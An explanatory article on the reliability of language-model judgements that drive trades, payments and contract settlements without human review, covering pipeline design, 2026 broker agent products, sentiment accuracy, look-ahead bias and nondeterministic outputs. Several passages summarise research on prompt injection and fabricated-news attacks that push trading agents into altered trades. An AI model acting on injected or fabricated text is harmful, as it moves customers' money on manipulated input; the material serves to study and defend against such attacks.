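# Reliability of language-model judgements that trigger financial actions without human review

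## How a model's reading of a text becomes a trade or a payment

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Researchers, brokers and individual investors now connect such models to software that moves money. The model reads a news headline, a company filing or a social media post and returns an answer, such as "good news for this company". The software then buys shares, makes a payment or settles a bet based on that answer. In some of these systems, no person reviews the answer before the money moves.

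Research on financial actions triggered by language models is still at an early stage. Fu (2025), in *The New Quant*, surveys more than fifty studies of language models in financial prediction and trading, and complains that their testing often falls short of what a trading desk would demand. In such systems, a *judgement* is the label, score or answer that the model gives for a text, and an *action rule* is the fixed rule that turns a judgement into a trade, a payment or a settlement. Some problems come from bad judgements, but many come from the steps before and after them.

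### One headline, from the news feed to the order

Trading firms rarely publish how their systems work. The nearest substitute is a system that Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov built from published components so they could attack it (*Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, 2026). It trades ten large American stocks, and they ran it as a *backtest*, which replays a trading rule on past prices and news.

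The system first needs news, which it can buy from a vendor or scrape from websites. Rizvani and colleagues used the vendor Refinitiv, which returned headlines such as "Nvidia shares surge 13%, lift market value a record $330 billion". A news item may already be old, false or tampered with when the system receives it. In a *prompt injection*, somebody places text in the input that is intended to give the model new instructions. A *fabricated-news attack* uses a false but ordinary-looking report, without instructions, that the system treats as evidence (some papers call this information injection). The obvious protection is *corroboration*, a requirement that independent sources confirm a claim before the system acts on it, but a strict check also delays true news. The share of genuine inputs that a safeguard wrongly blocks or discounts is its *false-positive rate*.

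The system must next decide which company the headline concerns. The Nvidia headline turned up in searches for both Nvidia and Microsoft, because the article underneath mentions Microsoft, whose shares had fallen 1%. A system that relied on the search results would have counted Nvidia's good news as Microsoft's. Rizvani and colleagues used a language model to do the matching, checked about 7,000 of its matches by hand and found no mistakes. But the system can also fail to match an item to any company. Of nine items mentioning Nvidia on 1 August 2024, it matched eight and left the ninth, which was clearly positive, unmatched.

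FinBERT, a language model specialised in financial writing, then receives the headline and returns a score between −1 (bad news) and 1 (good news). The nine Nvidia items scored between −0.29 and 0.91. A score can be wrong, and it can also be inconsistent or poorly calibrated. *Output consistency* is the share of repeated runs on the same input that give the same result. It can differ depending on whether one compares the model's text or the decision that follows, since two differently worded answers can lead to the same trade. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

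A correct score can still lead to a poor trade. The Nvidia headline is good news about a rise that has already happened, so a system that buys on it the next morning pays the higher price.

The system then blends the score with other information. It averages the day's scores for each company, and then averages the last seven days. A second model, which sees only past prices, forecasts tomorrow's price, and the system expresses that forecast as a fractional change from today's. The two numbers go into one sum:

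combined signal = (price weight × forecast change) + (news weight × seven-day news score)

The weights add up to 1, and Rizvani and colleagues tuned them on earlier data. The system buys if the combined signal exceeds a threshold, sells short (bets that the price will fall) if the signal is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. It allocates the same fixed fraction of the capital to each active signal.

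An example with invented numbers shows how one misread headline can change a trade. Suppose that eight headlines match a company today and the model scores one of them −0.9 when it should be 0.9. The day's average drops by 0.225, and the seven-day average by about 0.03. Suppose also that the correct seven-day score was 0.30, the forecast is a rise of 0.5%, the weights are 0.9 for price and 0.1 for news, and the threshold for buying is 0.032. The correct signal is 0.0345, so the system should buy. With the misread headline the signal is 0.0313, and the system does nothing. Averaging reduces the effect of a mistake, which is enough on most days, but a small error can still change the decision when the signal is near the threshold. The rule also ignores how far the signal is above the threshold, so the system commits as much capital when the signal barely clears it as when the signal is very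 strong.

Finally, the system places the order at the next day's opening price. The price may have moved overnight, and trading costs reduce the gain. In a backtest, the delay guards against one form of *look-ahead bias*, the inflation of results by information from after the test date. Using a language model can introduce another form, because its training data may include what happened next.

In the 14-month backtest, the system earned 7.9% with the price forecast alone and 19.22% when it also used news scores. The difference helps explain why people build such systems, but it comes from a single simulation on ten heavily covered companies, so it is limited evidence of what they will earn.

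Working systems often have more parts than this one. Fu lists calibration layers and confidence filters among the common additions. A confidence filter allows *abstention*, in which the system takes no action or passes the case to a person because confidence is too low. A *position cap* is a cruder limit, enforced outside the model, on how much one decision can buy, sell or pay.

### Label, trade or settle

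In the system above, the model only labels the text. Somebody wrote the action rule beforehand, and the operator can inspect that rule, replay it and calculate the largest trade that any score could trigger. For roughly this reason, Fu recommends separating the production of signals from the allocation of money.

An agent, a model that can use tools and take actions, removes that separation by choosing the trade itself. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a small agent for their experiments, with 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. Each trading day it receives prices, technical indicators and a bundle of news and posts. It returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, a price at which to take profits and a price at which to cut losses. If this agent buys far too much, it is hard to tell whether it misread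 the news, read it correctly but gave it too much weight, or got the quantity wrong, because there is no intermediate score to check. Any firm limit on the damage has to come from outside the agent.

Wang and Saxena measure the model's decision, not its reading of the text. Their *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the decision differs, in either action or quantity, from the decision without the attack. An attack can therefore count as a success even if it doesn't produce the trade the attacker wanted.

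A model can also settle a contract. In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen. The mechanism that establishes what happened, so that a contract or prediction market can pay out, is called an *oracle*. When a language model is the oracle, its answer decides who gets the money, without being combined with a price forecast or averaged over seven days. The payout may be final, whereas a trader who discovers a mistaken purchase can sell again, usually at some loss.

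### What people caught, and what they missed

Misleading text moved share prices long before language models could trade. According to press accounts of the time, a 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced without its date on a Florida newspaper's website on 8 September 2008. United had left bankruptcy in 2006. Google's news crawler picked the article up as new, and an employee of an investment research firm then put a summary on traders' Bloomberg terminals. The share price fell by about three-quarters before the exchange halted trading, and recovered most of the loss that day after the company denied the story.

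Automation certainly helped spread the article, because the crawler treated an old story as new. Some programs of the period did trade on news, but it is still unclear how much of the selling came from programs that read the story, programs that followed the falling price, and people who believed the story. A person was also part of the chain, at a point where checking the date would have stopped it.

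The second case was deliberate. On 23 April 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena recount that the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes of the denials. Commentators blamed programs that scanned Twitter for alarming words. The speed makes this plausible, but, as in the first case, nobody can say with confidence how much of the selling those programs did.

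In both cases, readers understood the text correctly. A bankruptcy is terrible news for an airline's shareholders, and a bomb at the White House is bad for share prices, so a perfect labeller would have correctly given each text a strongly negative score. The problems were the date of the bankruptcy story and the origin of the bomb report, which a more accurate model wouldn't have fixed.

Wang and Saxena argue that autonomy removes the human check, since a supervised trading desk had three minutes to flag the tweet while an agent reasons in milliseconds. They overstate how well the desks' check worked, because the $136 billion disappeared during those same three minutes. People did respond well by telephoning, comparing other outlets, issuing denials and halting trading, but most of this came after the fall had begun. Wang and Saxena also exaggerate the speed of agents. By their own account,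 more elaborate trading agents, which call a model many times, take minutes over each decision. The system that Rizvani and colleagues built waits overnight, which is long enough for somebody to read every headline behind an order. Leaving the person out of such a system is a choice about cost and convenience that has little to do with speed.

Software could compare news outlets and dates as a careful person would, and faster, but someone has to build in that check. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading schemes and found none that both verified the source of a news item and cross-checked the item against other outlets.

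### What brokers offer in 2026

Retail brokers began selling access to such agents this year, and they differ on whether a person must approve each order. Most rely on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model use outside services.

Interactive Brokers lets a customer connect Claude, ChatGPT or Grok to an account and have it draft a trade, but the draft waits in a separate tab until the customer submits it. The firm's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* states, "Instructions never become orders automatically." Chmiel (2026) described the same approval requirement in *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* when the service launched. Wang and Saxena list the firm among those that followed Robinhood in letting agents trade, which blurs the difference between drafting an order and submitting one.

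Public.com, a smaller broker, sells something closer to a standing order. The customer describes a plan in ordinary language, and Public says the resulting agent runs whenever the customer's conditions are met. The customer seems to consent once, to the plan, but Public's explanation doesn't make clear whether they can also insist on approving each order. According to the launch text in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, the agent makes no independent decisions, and the examples there support this. One moves cash when a bank balance passes $20,000, and another buys insurance against a fall when an index of market volatility reaches 25. These triggers are numbers, so the model's main job is presumably to turn the customer's sentence into a rule. But Public also gives an example triggered by an announcement from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and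 there something has to interpret a text before money moves.

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood opened a beta in which customers connect their own agents to a dedicated account, at first to trade only shares, and promised order previews "when appropriate" (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent told to act without asking can place trades without the customer's confirmation. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating and placing an order, which suggests that an agent can place an order without previewing it. The May launch also included a virtual credit card that agents can use for purchases up to a limit the customer sets. Each purchase needs the customer's approval only if the customer has switched that requirement on.

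On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a version for people with no technical knowledge, built into its app. Trade approval is on by default, as Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* confirms, and the customer can switch it off at any time. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, instead describes approval as something users can opt for, which would make unattended trading the default. Roberts also reports that the agents would reach all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers that week, whereas Robinhood announced them as "coming soon" to eligible customers in the United States.

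It is also hard to tell how much unattended trading already happens. Robinhood reports more than 150,000 customers with agent accounts and almost 30 million uses of its tools a day. Roberts describes the second figure as 30 million transactions, but the tools include looking up a price or checking a balance, so the number of trades must be lower, perhaps far lower. None of these figures shows how many customers have turned off approvals. A planned feature called Loops will repeat an instruction around the clock, and Robinhood's example is a strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. Any trade it finds would have to wait until morning if approvals were on, which will give customers a reason to turn them off.

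## How often language models misread financial news

A language model's judgement of financial news can be correct in two senses: it can match the label that people would give the text, or it can match what the price does next. Researchers call both "accuracy", but a high figure for one doesn't imply a high figure for the other. Suppose a retailer's annual profit rises by 10% when investors had expected 15%. Almost anyone would label the headline "Retailer's profit up 10%" as good news, and a language model that does the same has read it correctly. But the shares fall because the price already allowed for a bigger rise, and a system that bought them based on the label loses money.

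The effect of news on prices also depends on the state of the economy. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a report that American employers hired more people than forecast. Shares may rise on it when inflation is falling, but drop when the economy is overheating, because higher interest rates become more likely. The review also describes an experiment in which a wealth management firm showed people the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal* and let them bet on the S&P 500. Although the participants presumably understood what they read, they got the direction right only 51.5% of the time. About 45% of them lost money, and 16% went bust. News about a single company may be easier to trade on, since front pages are mostly about the economy as a whole.

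### Agreement with people

The usual test of how well language models read financial news is Financial PhraseBank, a set of 4,845 English sentences from such news. Between five and eight people with financial knowledge labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral, and the majority vote counts as the right answer. The annotators were supposed to judge the likely short-term effect on the share price, but the dataset contains no prices to check their labels against.

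Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, ran three OpenAI models on the whole set without showing them any labelled examples. Adding up the correct answers in their error tables gives an accuracy of 77.4% for GPT-4o, 76.5% for GPT-4.1 and 67.4% for o3-mini, a small model built for reasoning. A program that answered "neutral" every time would have scored 59%.

Human annotators also disagreed about these sentences, and were unanimous on fewer than half of them. They agreed 98.7% of the time when the choice was between positive and negative, but only 75.2% of the time when it was between positive and neutral, because companies describe even routine events in cheerful language. GPT-4o also had trouble telling positive from neutral. It confused positive with negative in about 0.2% of sentences, but labelled 11.8% of all sentences positive when most annotators had labelled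 them neutral. It scored 0.895 where the annotators were unanimous and 0.561 where barely more than half of them agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the three labels equally.

About a third of the sentences that GPT-4o labelled positive were neutral according to human readers, as were nearly half of those that o3-mini labelled positive. The typical misreading therefore leads a system that buys on good news to trade when there is no real news, which costs it fees and exposes it to price changes. Selling on good news is a much rarer mistake, at least on sentences this short.

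Training on labelled examples improves accuracy. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (Kirtac, 2026) reports 84.2% accuracy for LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a nearly identical copy of PhraseBank, with 70% of the sentences used for training and 15% kept for the test. Newer and larger models may do better. But the human annotators' choices between positive and neutral conflict a quarter of the time, so a model that scored close to 100% would partly be imitating these particular annotators. A single accuracy figure also does not measure how often a label changes when the model is run again or the sentence is reworded.

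### Which sentences cause trouble

Kirtac had two people sort 1,200 news articles by the feature that makes them hard to interpret. For each group, Kirtac compared the trained LLaMA-3, the smaller FinBERT, and a method that counts positive and negative words from a list.

| Main difficulty in the article | LLaMA-3 | FinBERT | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one clear tone) | 81.2% | 75.6% | 64.1% |
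| Negation | 78.1% | 68.1% | 46.2% |
| Contrast between clauses | 80.3% | 69.4% | 43.8% |
| Company forecasts | 82.6% | 71.2% | 49.1% |
| Numbers | 77.4% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| Unclear event | 75.9% | 66.7% | 47.2% |

The test articles have price labels, so "correct" in this table appears to mean agreement with the later price. The table therefore shows where predictions are less accurate, which is only indirect evidence of misreading.

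Negation is the simplest case. A word list scores "No disruption to production after factory fire" as bad news because it contains "disruption" and "fire", even though the news is reassuring. FinBERT, which Rizvani and colleagues' trading system relies on, has a related weakness. Vamvourellis and Mehta found that it consistently misread improvements described in negative words, such as "smaller loss" or "falling costs", while all the OpenAI models they tested read them correctly.

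A second type of headline combines good results with a worse forecast: "Quarterly revenue beats estimates, company cuts outlook for the year." Investors usually care more about the forecast. LLaMA-3 beats FinBERT by about 11 percentage points on both contrast and company forecasts, and Kirtac reports that the strongest models give more weight to the forecast in such headlines. Mixed wording can also produce a weak label. *SenseAI* (2026), which describes a dataset of model judgements reviewed by people, gives the example "strong revenues despite market conditions", which a model rated only slightly bullish because of the last three words. A human reader might well do the same, but the strong revenues would then fail to trigger an action rule with a high threshold.

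Interpreting figures requires arithmetic and a sense of scale. A loss of $2 million is good news if the company lost $9 million the year before. A 1% rise in sales is harder to classify. Human annotators generally labelled small rises positive, while models that reasoned at length sometimes labelled them neutral or negative because the gain was too small to matter. As Vamvourellis and Mehta acknowledge, the models' reasoning is economically sound, and only the later share price could show which label was right.

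A single sentiment score can't be right for both companies when a headline is bad for one and good for the other, as in "AMD warns of slowing demand as Nvidia reports robust orders". The same problem arises when a headline combines news about a company with news about the whole market. In *Target-aware Financial Sentiment*, Shasharina and Johnsen gave FinBERT the invented headline "Tech stocks flat, investors cautious, Nvidia shares rally", and it returned a confident negative. FinBERT measures the tone of the whole text, and users can't specify which company to judge. When they instructed a general language model to judge only the named company, it handled their examples correctly. However, they give no overall accuracy, and some of the answers they treat as correct are debatable. For example, they count "Nvidia shares rise, but investors worry about valuations" as negative, a label that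 depends more on how cautious one chooses to be than on what the headline says.

Published accuracy figures can exclude this kind of error. Kirtac kept only stories about a single firm, which removed more than a third of the initial 3.1 million news items. An unattended system reading a live feed would receive those stories too and need its own rule for skipping them.

### Labels after step-by-step reasoning

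Writing out its reasoning before answering usually helps a language model with mathematics and logic. Vamvourellis and Mehta tested whether it also helps with sentiment. Their four prompts asked for the label alone, brief reasoning and then the label, long reasoning and then the label, or the label and then an explanation. GPT-4o matched the human answers best of all when it was asked for the label alone. The worst match came from o3-mini, which reasons internally whatever the prompt.

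o3-mini's poor result could also be due to its smaller size, so it is more informative to compare the same model with and without reasoning. Adding a short line of reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 77.4% to 74.1%, and GPT-4.1's from 76.5% to 67.2%. Most of GPT-4.1's extra errors were neutral sentences that it now labelled positive or negative. This can happen when a model reads too much into a sentence, as when o3-mini inferred that a business was growing from a sentence that only mentioned its presence in a few American towns. Asking for the explanation after the label lowered accuracy less than asking for it first, which is useful to an operator who wants a written reason on file for each trade.

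When o3-mini was prompted to reason at length, its longest answers were the least accurate. Its score fell from 0.850 in the shortest fifth of its answers to 0.446 in the longest fifth. Vamvourellis and Mehta suspect overthinking. But hard sentences probably lead to both longer answers and more errors, so length may reflect difficulty more than it causes mistakes.

The limited evidence on newer reasoning models is consistent with this. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compares versions with and without reasoning from three newer families of open models (Qwen3, Granite and Magistral) on sentiment tasks, and argues that reasoning can be counterproductive when the answer follows from simple pattern recognition. Neither comparison includes the strongest commercial models of 2026. The closest test of this year's models, Jackson Wang's *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), covers trading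 decisions instead of sentiment. Wang had five models from four companies decide whether to trade around earnings reports and bad news, in one step or several, and found that splitting the decision made little difference.

PhraseBank measures how well a model agrees with people's quick impressions, so a model that treats a 1% rise in sales as unimportant scores lower even if the market doesn't react either. A lower score therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes a model worse at trading.

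### Agreement with the later price

Lopez-Lira and Tang started much of this research in 2023 with *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, which found that ChatGPT's scores for headlines predicted the next day's returns. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reproduces the main result with different headlines, finding that a one-step improvement in the model's signal went with a 0.21% higher return the next day. The effect is statistically strong but small compared with the standard deviation of the same shares' daily returns, which was about 4.3%. On a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped returns, a trader who followed the signal would be right about 52% of the time. According to Zhang and Zhang, the original effect was strongest for bad news and small companies, and a cost of 0.2% in daily trading would have made the strategy unprofitable.

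Kirtac and Germano (2024), in *Sentiment trading with large language models*, reported a far higher figure. They took 965,375 Refinitiv articles published between 2010 and 2023 and trained models to predict whether a share would beat the market over three days. The best, an open Meta model called OPT, was right 74.4% of the time. A portfolio built on its scores gained 355% in two years, after costs of 10 basis points (0.1%) per trade.

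Two design choices weaken that result. The three days began on the day of publication, so an article reporting that a share had jumped that morning counted as a correct prediction of the jump. Kirtac and Germano also drew their test articles at random from the whole period, so a model could be trained on Tuesday's report on a merger and tested on Monday's report on the same merger. They removed near-identical articles, but a separately written report on the same event would have passed that filter.

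Kirtac's study of September 2026 replaces the random split with a split by date and handles timing more carefully. It trains the models on news up to the end of 2023 and tests them on 190,236 items from June 2024 to January 2026. Accuracy held up under these stricter rules. FinBERT scored 71.3%, compared with 72.2% in the 2024 study, and the best model, now LLaMA-3, reached 78.7%. The word list got 50.3%. Each day the simulated portfolio bought the fifth of the shares with the highest scores and sold short the fifth with the lowest, paying 5 basis points per trade and trading at most 10% of a share's daily dollar volume. The LLaMA-3 version gained 180% over the 20 months, against 35% for the Nasdaq Composite index. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was 2.85, which is exceptionally high for any strategy.

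The same method did much worse on public data. Accuracy fell to 61.2%, the Sharpe ratio to 0.92 and the gain to 41%. Kirtac attributes the drop to less precise timestamps and less precise matching of news to companies. The choice of companies may also matter. The public test covers only members of the S&P 500, whose prices adjust to news quickly, and Kirtac finds that the scores predict returns better for shares that trade less. Kirtac also reports that the models rank in the same order at trading costs of up to 50 basis points, but doesn't give the returns at that level, which a prospective trader would need to know.

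Some of the published figures can't be right. For the word list, Kirtac reports that 51.1% of the positive cases and 52.4% of the negative ones were correct. Overall accuracy has to lie between those two numbers, yet the reported figure is 50.3%. Kirtac also reports that the word-list portfolio lost 9%, but its average daily return of +0.08% would have compounded to a gain of roughly 30% at the reported volatility. The paper is still under revision at a journal, and these errors are a reason to wait for the final version.

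A bigger concern is that Kirtac's returns may include overnight price moves that nobody who bought at the open could have earned. Kirtac assigns news released after the market closes to the next trading day, and appears to use standard daily returns, which run from one close to the next. If so, the next day's return includes the jump between the evening's close and the morning's open, which the news itself may have caused. Kirtac describes no step that removes this jump.

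The benchmark in Wang's *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) suggests how much mistiming news could matter. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised outlook, and sells short after a miss or a cut. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When he used the time of publication and bought at the next open, it lost 6.7. Most of the difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close, where the rule earned 103.0 basis points per trade by the first method and lost 8.3 by the second.

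Wang then had six models from four companies trade 56 large American shares in 91 simulated runs, where the models saw each headline only after its publication. No run had a significant *alpha*, the return that remains after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to common styles of investing. For two of the models, removing the headlines or replacing them with another company's made no difference to the agent's earnings. The agents bought the shares with the most positive news scores, but those scores had a correlation of 0.004 with returns over the next five days. A word list produced the scores, so this correlation is weak evidence about a language model's own judgement. However, the agents also saw the headlines, and could have corrected the scores if they had found information there that the scores missed.

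Wang's study of earnings and bad news tests fairly directly whether a model does better when asked how much of the news the price already includes. After 409 bad-news falls of 3% or more, the agents that worked in stages estimated how large a fall the news justified, compared it with the actual fall, and decided whether to buy. Within 20 trading days, 31.2% of the shares fell a further 10%, while 47.0% regained at least half of the day's loss. An agent based on Google's Gemini called almost every fall an overreaction and bought after 96% of them. No agent's selection did better than buying every share that fell.

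These results cover large companies and agents that trade at the next day's open. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) finds that prices continue to drift after earnings and analyst news, and cites earlier work across 16 markets in which the effect of news lasted for days in small stocks. Trading on news about small stocks may therefore still be profitable, because fewer people read it, though these stocks also cost the most to trade. Even a useful sentiment score may add little to a price-forecasting model. In *Impact of LLMs news Sentiment Analysis on Stock Price Movement Prediction*, Siala, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) added news sentiment to several such models, and only some of them improved, and only slightly.

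### Backtests and the model's memory

Correct timestamps can't prevent look-ahead bias if the model's training data covers what happened after the news was published. The training data for a model trained in 2025 includes accounts of the pandemic and of which companies did well in it. If a backtest gives the model a headline from early 2020 about a maker of video-calling software, it can label the news positive because its training data covers the next two years. The system would appear to interpret news well in the backtest but would lose that advantage on the first day of real trading.

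The most direct test is to withhold the news. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, no market data and asked how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. In the earnings study, Wang gave the same model only a company's ticker symbol and the relevant dates, and asked how the shares reacted to the results. He also ran the trading agents both with the companies' names and "blind", after removing names, dates and recognisable products. Performance fell sharply after the *training cutoff*, the date at which a model's training data ends.

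| Test by Wang | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna recalls 20-day share moves (correlation with actual moves) | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna recalls the direction of earnings reactions | 59.2% | 53.3% |
| Gemini-based agent trades before earnings with company names shown (basis points per announcement) | +32.6 | −25.5 |

The uncertainty range around the 0.25 includes zero. The Gemini-based agent profited before the cutoff only when it could see the company's name, which suggests it was relying on memory. A much simpler strategy, buying ahead of every announcement, also explains some of the agents' apparent skill before earnings. The agents mostly did this, and doing it for all 598 announcements earned an average of 18.1 basis points each after costs, nearly all of it in 2020.

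A statistical test can detect recall without hiding any information from the model. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* estimates how likely the model is to have known each case from training, and finds that the model's signal works better where that likelihood is high. An increase of one standard deviation in the likelihood raised the signal's effect by 0.067 percentage points, about a third of the 0.21% effect in the reproduction of Lopez-Lira and Tang. Recall therefore seems to explain some of that result, but by this measure not all of it.

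Researchers can also build models that have no knowledge of later events. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from text that stops at a given year. To verify the cutoffs, it measures how well each model predicts text from different years, and the predictions get steadily worse after the cutoff. Comparing models with and without later knowledge gives the size of the look-ahead bias. This bias added 26.4 basis points to the measured link between scores and returns for the instruction-following version of DatedGPT, and 40.1 for the base version of another family, PIT. A third family, ChronoGPT, showed no significant bias, but its scores predicted little in the first place. This method requires training a new model for every date, which nobody can do for the large commercial models that people connect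 to brokerage accounts.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no retraining. The method first uses a prompt designed to bring out what the model has memorized about a company and date. It then subtracts the predictions based on that memorized information from those the model makes when given the news, and the strength of the subtraction depends on the company and date. The method can only remove the influence of memorized information that the first prompt brings out.

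The replay software can leak the future as well. Wang's check replays the model's recorded answers on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If any input the model received before that day changes, future information has leaked in. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, but only when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made a decision. With fixed dates, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

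The safest approach is to test only on news from after the training cutoff, but this leaves little data. Wang found that the 95% uncertainty range for a typical run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, enough to include both a worthless strategy and an outstanding one. Kirtac reports a much narrower range, from 2.31 to 3.34, for a 20-month test. The standard formula for a period of that length gives a wider range, roughly 1.3 to 4.4, but this is still well above zero. The test also begins after the latest training cutoff Meta disclosed for the LLaMA-3 family, so neither luck nor memory easily explains the result. The overnight price jump might explain it, and Kirtac could check by recalculating the returns from the opening price.

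## Whether the same news gets the same judgement twice

Most of the accuracy figures above come from asking a model about each headline once. A second attempt might produce a different label and therefore a different trade. Inconsistency also makes a system hard to check. If it buys a share on Monday and the operator gets "neutral" when replaying the same headline on Friday, the operator can't use the replay to explain the purchase. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) points out that banks may have to reproduce a decision for a regulator months or years later.

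An answer can change when somebody runs the model again, rewords the prompt, upgrades the model or switches to another company's model. A model can also give contradictory answers to related questions. A consistent model isn't necessarily accurate, since one that labels every headline "positive" never changes its answer.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should give the same output.

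A language model often judges the same news differently the second time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,234 to 1,230, so adding 4 to 1,230 twice leaves it at 1,230. If the computer adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

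A server handles many customers' requests in one batch. When the batch size changes, the software may divide the sums differently among the chip's processors, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. This changes the tokens' scores only slightly, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. The same headline from a trader can therefore get a different answer when other customers are sending more requests.

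Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. Changing the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) changed the result. The lab concluded that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed for inconsistent answers, wasn't the main cause.

To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched. The fix slows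 the model down. In a test with a smaller model, the improved version of the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42, although the lab had done little to optimise it.

The Feynman texts first differed after a hundred tokens, and the difference didn't change the meaning, because Queens is part of New York City. Rounding has few chances to change the output when a model writes only a one-word label, but hundreds when it writes a page of reasoning first. It is also most likely to change a label when two labels are nearly tied. Such near-ties are presumably most common for sentences that human annotators also split between positive and neutral.

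People who run their own model can apply the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building it into SGLang, a program for serving language models. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a study of trading agents, used a locally served model set up to give repeatable answers. Over 99.8% of repeated calls returned identical replies, even weeks apart, which still allows up to two changed replies per thousand calls.

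Customers who connect a commercial model to a brokerage account have much less control and may not even be able to set the temperature. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) report in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the services they used to access GPT-5.6 and Claude didn't accept a temperature setting.

### The same text or the same decision

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports, writing database queries, and writing short client summaries in a fixed format. They made 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature, and counted two outputs as identical only if the text matched exactly.

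| Model | Questions, temperature 0 | Questions, temperature 0.2 | Queries, temperature 0 | Summaries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

These figures are imprecise because each cell has only 16 runs. The 95% range for GPT-OSS-120B's 12.5% runs from 3.5% to 36.0%, and even a perfect score is consistent with a true rate as low as 80.6%. Khatchadourian and Franco write that GPT-OSS-120B scored 12.5% on every task at every temperature, but their results show 31.3% for database queries at temperature 0.2.

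They conclude that banks should prefer small models because the architecture of very large ones makes them inconsistent. The Feynman test contradicts this explanation. Qwen3-235B has nearly twice as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, yet its output became perfectly repeatable when Thinking Machines Lab changed only the software that served it. GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers, which may give small differences more chances to grow.

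Exact matching is a sensible test for a bank that must show a regulator the same document twice, but it is a poor measure of whether a trade would change. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B for a single probability to four decimal places. They set the temperature to 1 and used a new random seed for each of five passes, which should have made the answers vary more, yet 95% of the answers were identical across all five passes. Their use of a different provider from IBM's may explain part of the gap, but a single number can also vary in far fewer ways than a paragraph.

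Wang and Saxena measured how often their GPT-4o-mini trading agent's decisions varied without any attack. For each of 15 stocks, they ran the agent ten times on the same ordinary input at temperature 0.1 and compared the action and number of shares with its decision at temperature zero. None of the 150 decisions differed.

This makes it unlikely that the attack results are noise, but it is weaker evidence that the agent is stable in general. The 150 runs cover only 15 situations, and repeats of one situation aren't independent. When an attack worked on all 15 stocks, Wang and Saxena treated the stocks as the independent units and calculated that the true success rate could be as low as 82%. By the same reasoning, the decision could be unstable for up to 18% of stocks even though it didn't change for any of these 15.

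Other tests did find unstable decisions. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran 100 invented cases three times each on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Half were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. On average, 95.1% of Terra's runs and 94.2% of Sonnet 5's gave the most common decision for the case. A case still scores 67% when one of its three runs disagrees, so if no case received three different decisions, about 15% of Terra's cases and 17% of Sonnet 5's included a run that disagreed.

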